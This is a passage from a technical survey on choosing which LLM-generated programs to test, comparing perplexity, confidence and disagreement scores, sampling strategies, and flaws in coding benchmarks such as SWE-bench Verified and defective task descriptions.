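Random cases also help the team detect a misleading score. On BigCodeBench, two of the four models Rathnasuriya and Yang studied were more confident in their failing programs than in their passing ones, so a tester who checked only low-confidence programs would have found few of the failures. Failures among the random cases would have revealed that the ranking was reversed.

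The same weighting can help a team decide which programs don't need tests. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to label many programs as correct or incorrect without testing all of them. The method accepts a program without testing it if an uncertainty score, such as perplexity, is below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the method tests a random sample of programs, weights each result by the inverse of that program's chance of being tested, and calculates an upper bound on the share of all programs that would be wrongly accepted at a given threshold. This bound must stay below a limit that the user sets.

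If a team had accepted without testing the quarter of MBPP+ programs in which Qwen2.5-Coder was most confident, it would have accepted 19 wrong programs out of all 378, an error of 5% by this measure. A team with a limit of 1% would have had to test many of the programs in that quarter.

### Evidence from code-classification models

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, by Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (presented at ISSTA 2026, a software-testing conference), is the broadest comparison of selection methods on code. They tested whether findings from image classifiers also hold for language models that classify code. They used 17 fine-tuned models on three tasks: clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing), finding security vulnerabilities, and detecting technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain).

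The study deliberately excluded code generation. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so its confidence is a single probability, whereas a generated program has a probability for every token and there is no settled way to combine them into one score. The results therefore concern how to use a risk score once a team has one, and do not establish that program likelihood is a good score.

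The researchers tested seven scores, which they call features. Four come from the probabilities the model assigns to the labels: confidence, entropy, the gap between the top two labels, and DeepGini, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The other three measure surprise, meaning how far a case's hidden state is from those of the training examples. One of these, called "likelihood-based", uses the density of hidden states rather than the probability of the text.

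They combined the features with 12 selection strategies and used simple random choice as the thirteenth. Each strategy draws a sample that also allows an estimate of the model's accuracy, rather than just taking the top of a sorted list. The table shows results for some of the strategies with 200 checks and confidence as the feature. "Error" is the typical error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

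| Strategy | Clone detection: failures / error | Technical debt: failures / error | Vulnerabilities: failures / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.6 / 2.5 | 79.8 / 3.4 | 77.0 / 3.4 |
| RHC-S | 83.4 / 9.1 | 101.9 / 11.7 | 92.1 / 12.5 |
| DeepEST | 76.3 / 5.6 | 101.8 / 8.2 | 94.8 / 8.5 |
| SUPS | 44.5 / 2.6 | 88.8 / 3.2 | 83.0 / 3.7 |
| KCenterHT | 41.7 / 1.9 | 80.2 / 2.8 | 75.7 / 3.1 |

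RHC-S draws risky cases with higher probability and never draws the same case twice. DeepEST favours cases similar to those it has already selected, but each time has some chance of choosing uniformly at random instead. Both found more failures than random choice on every task, from about 20% more on vulnerabilities to about 100% more on clones. Their accuracy estimates were two to four times as far off as those from random choice.

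KCenterHT had the opposite result. It divides the cases into groups that cover the whole range of risk, then samples at random within each group. If group $p$ contains $N_p$ of the $N$ cases, and $s_p$ of the $n_p$ checked cases fail, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\theta=\sum_p\frac{N_p}{N}\cdot\frac{s_p}{n_p}$$

The tester with 190 checks would get the same 19.8% from this formula by treating the riskiest 100 cases as one group and the other 900 as another. KCenterHT gave some of the most accurate estimates on all three tasks but found hardly any more failures than random choice. SUPS, which draws cases in proportion to their risk and can draw the same case twice, was a compromise that found about 8% to 11% more failures than random choice, with a similar error.

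Overall, confidence and the gap between the top two labels were the most reliable features for finding failures. On some tasks, a surprise measure called DSA did better. It divides the distance to the nearest training example with the predicted label by the distance to the nearest one with a different label. With DSA, RHC-S found 96.8 failures in clone detection, and another strategy found 126.2 in technical debt. DSA requires the training data and the model's hidden states, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

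Very unequal probabilities can make an estimate unstable, since one failure with a selection probability of 0.01 counts as 100. One remedy is to give each checked case the weight $w_i=1/\pi_i$ and divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,y_i}{\sum_{i\in S}w_i}$$

When the researchers applied this formula to clone detection with DeepGini, the typical error fell from 35 percentage points to 6. The formula didn't help in every setting, and 6 points is still more than twice the error of random choice.

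One comparison in the study looks wrong. PPS-systematic and pivotal sampling both select cases with probability proportional to their risk, so they should find about the same number of failures. But when confidence was used to measure risk on clone detection, PPS-systematic sampling found 59.7 failures and pivotal sampling found 41.8. This gap suggests a mistake or an unreported difference in how the researchers implemented the two strategies, and it is a reason for some caution about small differences between strategies.

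Scoring took a median of 146 seconds per 1,000 cases, nearly all of it to run the models. Calculating confidence or entropy from their output took less than a hundredth of a second. By comparison, if an expert needed five minutes per case, labelling 200 cases would take nearly 17 hours. The strategies ranked much the same for budgets from 50 to 800 cases.

### Disagreement between sampled programs

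Instead of scoring one program by its likelihood, a tester can ask for several programs and see whether they behave alike. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define incoherence as the probability that two programs written independently for the same task give different outputs on a random input:

$$I=P\big(\Pi_1(X)\neq\Pi_2(X)\big)$$

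Here $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ are the programs and $X$ is the input. If $f^*$ is the correct function, the system's error on the task is

$$E=P\big(\Pi(X)\neq f^*(X)\big)$$

Two programs that disagree can't both be right. The chance that they disagree is therefore at most the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong, which gives

$$I\leq 2E$$

If the programs disagree 30% of the time, the system must be wrong at least 15% of the time. The tester can establish this without a correct solution or token probabilities, whereas likelihood offers no comparable guarantee.

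The bound works in one direction only, because incoherence is zero when all the programs make the same mistake. The bound also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, which isn't true when a request doesn't specify what should happen in some cases.

Valentin and colleagues measured incoherence for 16 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 inputs generated by altering the benchmark's test inputs. Incoherence was above zero for 69% of the MBPP tasks where the programs made any errors, and for 66% of such tasks on HumanEval. Errors were less common on tasks with zero incoherence, where all the programs agreed, but they still occurred. Their average error was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

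More programs detected more errors, at a higher price. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on the 426 MBPP tasks.

| Programs per task | Tasks with errors detected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | $1.76 |
| 10 | 72% | $8.81 |
| 50 | 81% | $43.95 |

Ten programs cost about two cents per task, far less than a few minutes of an expert's time. Detection also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%, because the programs varied more.

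The researchers emphasise that incoherence produces no false positives, but this applies to the system's performance on a task, not to any particular program. Suppose nine of ten programs are correct and the tenth is wrong on every input. Incoherence is 0.18, which correctly indicates that the system sometimes fails. But if the system delivers one of the nine correct programs, a tester who checks it will find nothing wrong.

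### Predicting whether the delivered program fails

He, Sharma and David tested how well disagreement predicts whether the first program passes, using LiveCodeBench. They ran ten programs per task on ten inputs and grouped those with identical results. Their score measures how much the other groups differ from the group that contains the first program:

$$\text{DSDE}=\sum_{i\neq c}p_i\,d_{c,i}$$

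where $c$ is the first program's group, $p_i$ is the share of programs in group $i$, and $d_{c,i}$ is the average difference between the two groups' outputs over the inputs. If three of the ten programs differ from the first on half of the inputs and one differs on all of them, the score is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. They also tested a version called SDE, which compares every pair of groups:

$$\text{SDE}=\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

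| Model | AUROC of incoherence | AUROC of SDE | AUROC of DSDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.669 | 0.827 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.534 | 0.826 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.808 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 | 0.818 | 0.825 |

The low figures for incoherence are doubtful. When no program crashes, SDE is half of incoherence as Valentin and colleagues define it, so both scores give the same ranking. The gap must come from how the two methods treat crashes, from their different inputs, or from how He, Sharma and David implemented incoherence. They describe it as comparing the most common behaviour with the alternatives, which is not the published definition. The rows for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini are also almost identical apart from incoherence, although the models solved 31% and 49% of the tasks, so one row may contain a copying error.

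The researchers also computed the two new scores on inputs they made by altering the benchmark's tests, and a tester may not have such tests. When they generated inputs from the function's description alone, the AUROC of DSDE for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. On BigCodeBench, where a task often has several acceptable outputs, they had to compare which conditions of the task each program satisfied, and the AUROC was 0.668.

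### Likelihood and disagreement compared

For a direct comparison with likelihood, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tested both kinds of score on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three Gemini 2.5 models. Each model wrote one program by choosing its most probable tokens, then ten more at a temperature of 1.0. Instead of running the programs, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which ones would behave the same. They grouped the programs accordingly and calculated the entropy of the groups:

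$$\text{FE}=-\sum_{C}P(C)\log P(C)$$

where $P(C)$ is the share of programs in group $C$. The entropy is zero when all 11 programs behave alike.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models. Length-normalised likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it ranks programs exactly as perplexity does.

| Benchmark | Length-normalised likelihood | Most uncertain token | Functional entropy |
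|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (Python) | 0.704 | 0.776 | 0.851 |
| MultiPL-E (Java) | 0.597 | 0.651 | 0.674 |
| LiveSQLBench (SQL) | 0.613 | 0.676 | 0.756 |

Disagreement did better on all three benchmarks, though in Java it only slightly beat the score based on the most uncertain token. In Python, the gap was widest for the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 91% of the LiveCodeBench problems. Its likelihood score had an AUROC of only 0.580, compared with 0.829 for functional entropy. In the 1,000-case example, raising the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.85 would increase the number of failures among the 100 cases ranked riskiest from about 45 to about 72.

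Likelihood did worse on SQL here than in the earlier study of systems trained on Spider, where its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.79. It is apparently a less reliable signal when general models write harder queries.

Disagreement doesn't always have an advantage either. Rathnasuriya and Yang included eight scores based on several programs, and none reached 0.70 on their small open models. Their benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, are easier than LiveCodeBench and perhaps more uniform in difficulty. On a benchmark that mixes easy and very hard problems, a score can do well just by separating the two.

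To save money, a team could find the most uncertain token in every program, which takes no extra generation, and sample more programs only for the cases near its cut-off. Bouchard and colleagues found that five extra programs gave most of the benefit of ten. None of these studies tested this two-stage plan, and it would still miss programs that are wrong with high confidence unless the team also sampled some high-confidence cases at random.

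### Repeated failures

The riskiest cases may all fail for the same reason. Suppose 25 of the 38 failures in the example come from requests for the same report format, which the system always gets wrong. A tester who checks all 38 finds the same fault 25 times. If the other 13 failures have different causes, she has found 14 faults, and she might have found more by checking fewer of the similar requests.

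To avoid this, she can first group similar cases, check the riskiest one in each group, and return to a group only if time remains. Deciding which cases count as similar is difficult. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) points out that changing `<` to `<=` can make a correct program wrong while barely affecting measures of textual similarity. Its method has the model generate inputs for a task, runs several programs on them, and groups programs whose outputs all match.

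Comparing outputs works for programs that answer the same request. If two of them give identical outputs on the same inputs, the tester only needs to check one of them on those inputs. Programs for different requests usually can't be compared this way because they take different inputs. The tester could group them by the wording of the request before running them, then regroup the failures by error message or failed test. These groups are only a guide, because two programs can crash with the same message for different reasons.

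After grouping, fourteen is the better figure for deciding what to repair, but the failure rate still depends on all the failing cases, weighted by their chance of selection. The ranking experiments described here counted failing cases or tasks, so they don't show whether likelihood helps find a wider variety of faults.

### Access to token probabilities

A team that buys access to a model can use the model's own likelihood only if the provider returns token probabilities. The length-normalised score requires the probability of each token in the program, and entropy also requires the probabilities of the alternative tokens. Bouchard and colleagues calculated entropy from the $K$ most probable tokens at each position instead of the whole vocabulary, after rescaling those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1.

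In their experiments, the OpenAI and Google interfaces supplied enough information for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the three Gemini 2.5 models. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the results don't show what interfaces for newer models return. Before planning to use likelihood, a team should check the provider's documentation for the exact model it uses, including how many alternatives per token it can request and whether reasoning settings affect access.

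If the probabilities are unavailable, the team can score the text with a separate open model, ideally one trained on past records from the same system, as Grotov and Malykh did for coding agents. The team can also measure disagreement between programs, which doesn't require token probabilities. He, Sharma and David used this method on Claude Opus 4.5, but they needed ten programs per task and a safe place to run them.

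## Unusual cases that are not faulty

In the worked example, the tester checked the 100 programs that looked riskiest, and 62 of them were correct. With a score that weak, the tester spends most of their time on false alarms, so it helps to know what causes them. Some programs counted as failures are also acceptable, because the test that rejected them was wrong.

### Why correct cases can look unlikely

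A prompt or program can have a low likelihood for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the code works.

| Source of the low likelihood | Example | Why it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rare name or text | `label = "Valve KZQ-7731"` | the user asked for exactly this label |
| Specialist vocabulary | "Return the ankle-brachial index, given the ankle and arm pressures" | the program only has to divide one number by the other |
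| Uncommon method | `return (s[k] + s[~k]) / 2` | it gives the median of a sorted list `s` if `k` is half the list's length, rounded down |
| Little-used library | `tidelib.next_high_water(port)` | the company wrote `tidelib` itself, and the call matches its documentation |
| Language that the scoring model predicts poorly | `grep -c ERROR app.log` | it counts the lines containing "ERROR", as requested |

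A single text constant can noticeably raise the perplexity of a short program. A program of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each has a perplexity of 1.02. If eight of those tokens spell out a part number and have a probability of 0.1 each, the perplexity rises to 1.22. The increase should be smaller if the prompt contains the part number, because the model can copy it.

Specialist terms can make a request improbable without making it difficult. For example, the ankle-brachial index, which doctors use to detect narrowed arteries, is just one blood pressure divided by another. But a model that doesn't know the term will probably write the wrong program, and a tester can't determine from the prompt's likelihood whether the model knows it.

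The uncommon method in the table works because `~k` counts back from the end of the list. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, it averages 3 and 2 to get 2.5. It gives the correct median for every non-empty list of numbers, unlike the more familiar `sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]`.

A public scoring model was presumably not trained on `tidelib`, so it will assign a low likelihood to any call to the library, whether or not the function exists. The tester has to check the library's documentation to find out if it does.

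Code written by people also tends to be less predictable than code written by models. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether perplexity could distinguish people's solutions to programming puzzles from GPT-3.5's. The best perplexity method had an AUROC of 0.91 for C and C++. The study did not measure failures, but it suggests that a tester who ranks a mixed collection of code by perplexity may partly be sorting it by whether a person or a model wrote it.

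The layout of a program can lower its likelihood. In one example from the same study, CodeLlama gave the tab at the start of a line a probability of 0.20 and the word `return` 0.31. The next two tokens, `tf` and `.train`, belong to a machine-learning library and had much higher probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99.

### Perplexity in different programming languages

Kotti and colleagues found that the predictability of code depends on its programming language. The table ranks languages by the median perplexity of human-written files and gives the range of each language's rank across their 18 models.

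| Language | Rank across the 18 models (1 = most predictable) |
|---|---|
| Java | 1–3 |
| Go | 1–5 |
| C# | 1–6 |
| PHP, CSS, C++, JavaScript | no higher than 1, no lower than 8 |
| HTML, Python, C, Ruby, R, Perl | no higher than 7, no lower than 13 |
| Shell | always 14 |

Shell, the language of command-line scripts, ranked last in every model. The other languages formed two groups, and only two pairs from different groups ever swapped places, PHP with R and JavaScript with HTML, each in a single model.

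The relative sizes of the differences between languages were also very similar across models. The correlation between two models' median perplexities for the 14 languages was typically 0.95, with a minimum of 0.80. The perplexity values and the order of closely ranked languages varied by model. Removing comments barely changed the overall ranking.

Kotti and colleagues then scored a second collection of files, which shared nine languages with the first. The perplexity rankings of these languages in the two collections were positively correlated for every model, with a median correlation of 0.73 and a range of 0.30 to 0.85. PHP moved from fourth place to first. Nine languages are too few for precise estimates, but a team would be safer measuring typical perplexity on its own code than using values from someone else's.

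The researchers suggest that languages like Java are more predictable because programmers must declare each variable's type, which limits what can come next. This can't be the whole explanation, because C also requires type declarations and was among the least predictable languages.

A single cut-off for all languages would flag many Shell scripts only because they are written in Shell, and would miss Java programs that are unusual for Java. To avoid this, a tester can adapt the adjustment that Ray and colleagues made for types of line. The tester scores all programs with the same model, then calculates $z$, the number of standard deviations ($\sigma$) by which a program's log-perplexity exceeds the mean for its language.

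Suppose, with made-up numbers, that typical Java programs have a perplexity of 1.6, and that $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the natural log of perplexity, is 0.2. A Java program with a perplexity of 2.4 then has a $z$ of 2.0, which is quite unusual. If typical Shell scripts have a perplexity of 3.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.4, a script with a perplexity of 4.0 has a $z$ of only 0.26. A single perplexity cut-off of 3 would flag the Shell script and miss the Java program.

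Comparing programs only within a language hides real differences between languages. If a system fails twice as often in Shell as in Java, the team should spend more of its budget on Shell, but $z$ won't show this difference. Kotti and colleagues suggest stricter review of AI-written code in languages with high perplexity. Their data can't show whether that would help, because they scored code written by people and did not measure failures. The team would need to count its own system's failures in each language.

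### When the test is wrong

A program can do everything requested and still fail because the test checks for something more. Several recent studies have found this in widely used benchmarks. None of them measured likelihood, so it isn't known whether the affected prompts or programs were unusual.

In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 865 tasks from four benchmarks to find tasks that every model fails. All six failed on 114 tasks, 76 of which came from a set of 148 especially hard BigCodeBench tasks. Many failures were real errors. For example, on one HumanEval task about nested brackets, all the models wrote a solution to the better-known problem of checking whether brackets are balanced.

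On many BigCodeBench tasks, however, the prompt left out details that the test required. For instance, models passed only if they guessed the expected column names for a data file. On a task involving a range of internet addresses, Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two reserved addresses, as programmers normally do. Llama 3.3 70B followed the prompt literally, included every address and passed. One could argue that Claude's program was wrong or that the prompt was unclear. The researchers do not report how many of the 114 tasks had unfair tests.

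SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix real software problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
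|---|---|---|
| The test requires a particular implementation | 35.5% | A test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions |
| The test checks extra features | 18.8% | The original change fixed three problems, but the task describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns against extending it to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, but OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks outside that group. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics* also discusses a task from the web framework Django, in which the bug report describes a crash when a year is out of range. The test requires a specific return value that the report never gives, so it rejects fixes that prevent the crash but return something else.

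Memorization can help a model pass an unfair test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that has memorized the original fix would presumably also give it a high likelihood. On such tasks, likelihood might predict the test result because both depend on memorization, rather than because likely programs are more often correct.

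OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were found to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). These percentages can't be compared directly with the 59.4% from the earlier audit, which is a share of only the hard tasks.

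Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models' pass rate on these 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If OpenAI is right that about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of them. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete programs pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

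### Defective task descriptions

In *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) measured how much different defects in a request matter by damaging benchmark descriptions in three ways and leaving the tests unchanged. For example, they removed "in ascending order" from a request to sort a matrix. The table shows how much pass@1 fell for ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

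| Defect | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | 7.9 to 15.3 points | 5.1 to 10.8 points |
| Vaguer words and names | 1.3 to 12.2 points | 1.5 to 3.2 points |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.8 to 3.7 points | −0.5 to 1.6 points |

A negative number means the model did slightly better. On LiveCodeBench, whose descriptions are longer and include worked examples, most changes were within two points. The largest drop was four points, for GPT-5-mini when a requirement was missing.

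These results suggest that low prompt likelihood may be a poor guide to failures. Typing errors normally make a text less likely, yet they did little harm. Removing a requirement did the most harm, but it leaves a shorter, fluent sentence whose total likelihood is usually higher. A tester who checks the least likely prompts first might therefore start with the less harmful defects. Akli and colleagues did not measure the prompts' likelihood, so this prediction is untested.

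They also trained a small model to recognise defective descriptions and ran it on 456 original, undamaged ones. It flagged 83, 33 from MBPP and 50 from LiveCodeBench. Three researchers read the 33 MBPP descriptions and agreed that 24 lacked a necessary detail.

The LiveCodeBench descriptions were too long to inspect, so the researchers took the models' poor results as evidence that the 50 flagged descriptions were defective too. This evidence is weak because the models did about as poorly on LiveCodeBench as a whole. On average, 7.7 of the ten models failed each flagged task, and the paper's pass rates imply an average of 7.6 for the full benchmark. On MBPP, the corresponding averages are 6.7 for flagged tasks and 5.4 overall.

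The way an experiment presents its tasks may also cause false failures. For example, if a prompt doesn't name the function that the test will call, a correct program can fail because it uses another name. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 47% of the original MBPP tasks in this study, but only 11 of 378 (3%) in the study by Sharifloo and colleagues. The second study used a subset of MBPP, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

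### How flawed tests affect the evidence on likelihood

Incorrect failure labels also distort the AUROC. Suppose a share $m$ of the programs labelled as failures are in fact acceptable, and that their scores are distributed like those of passing programs. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=(1-m)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}+0.5\,m$$

If the true AUROC is 0.70 but 30% of the labelled failures are acceptable, the measured AUROC is 0.64, so flawed tests would make likelihood look less useful than it is.

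The error could also make the score look better than it is. A test that accepts only one implementation will tend to reject acceptable programs that work differently, and these may have low likelihoods. The score would then get credit for finding failures that aren't faults. Measuring the likelihood of the programs that auditors judged to be wrongly rejected would show which effect is larger.

### Checking a flagged case

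A tester can compare a high-perplexity program with others in the same language and of similar length, scored by the same model, before spending much time on it. If its perplexity is ordinary for that group, the score is no special reason to check it. Length matters even when the score is an average, because one odd token affects the average more in a short program. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also found perplexity unsuitable for short pieces of code when identifying AI-written programs.

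If the program still stands out, she can replace its unusual variable names with common ones, except any that the test or other code uses, and compute the perplexity again. A careful renaming doesn't change what the program does, so if the perplexity becomes ordinary, the names made it high. If it stays high, she should look for an uncommon method, an unfamiliar library or a mistake. Neither result proves that the program is right or wrong.

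To check an unusual prompt, the tester rewrites it in more common language, generates programs from both versions and runs the same test on them. For example, the tester could replace "Return the second quartile of the readings" with "Return the median of the readings", which means the same thing but is more familiar.

| Common wording | Rare wording | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | the rare wording is harmless |
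| passes | fails | the system has trouble with the rare wording |
| fails | fails | the task is difficult, the prompt lacks a detail or the test is wrong |
| fails | passes | the rewording removed or changed something important |

When the system passes with the common wording of a request but fails with the rare one, the tester has found a real weakness, because the request was valid and the system should have handled it. Prompt likelihood is meant to help testers find this kind of failure.

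Before drawing that conclusion, she must check that both prompts contain the same information. Changing "second quartile" to "middle value", for instance, would lose the rule for an even number of readings. Replacing "ankle-brachial index" with "ankle pressure divided by arm pressure" would add information. It gives the model the formula, so a pass might mean only that the model couldn't produce the formula from the original term. Names in the prompt carry information too. One altered description used by Akli and colleagues changed `delimeter` (the benchmark's own spelling) to `filler`, a more common word that describes the value less well.

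She also has to rule out chance by generating several programs from each wording. If both wordings pass half the time and she tries each once, the common one will pass and the rare one will fail in a quarter of cases. Suppose instead that she tries each 20 times, and the common wording passes 15 times and the rare one six times. A gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time if the wording made no difference.

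Test results can also vary randomly when the same program runs on the same test again. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) reports that six tasks from two benchmarks gave inconsistent results when the researchers reran identical code. They removed those tasks from their experiment.

If the program keeps failing, the tester should run the test on a reference solution. If that fails too, there is probably a problem with the test, the reference solution or the computer set-up, and the result isn't evidence against the system until the tester has fixed that problem. In the same 2026 study, the reference solutions for 20 of the 230 tasks in the CoderEval benchmark failed their own tests. The same happened with two tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ in the set-up used for *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026).

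Another check is to run a task's tests on an empty function, which should fail. In CoderEval, an empty function passed the tests for nine tasks, and a function that only returned a fixed value, such as zero, passed the tests for another 17. Passing these tests is not evidence that the system's program works.

A test can be unfair even if the reference solution passes it. *TestJack* (2026) points out that a reference solution includes choices the task leaves open, and that a test can require those choices. In the SWE-bench task with `get_annotation`, the original fix passes because it contains a function with that name. The tester needs to compare each requirement in the failed test with the request, or run the test on a second correct solution that works differently.

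A failed test counts against the system only when the failure comes from a real mistake in the code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) lists several reasons why previously accepted solutions failed after researchers added tests. Some of the new tests found a real mistake in a rare case. Others were too slow, used inputs that the task did not allow, or exposed unclear rules about the format of the answer.
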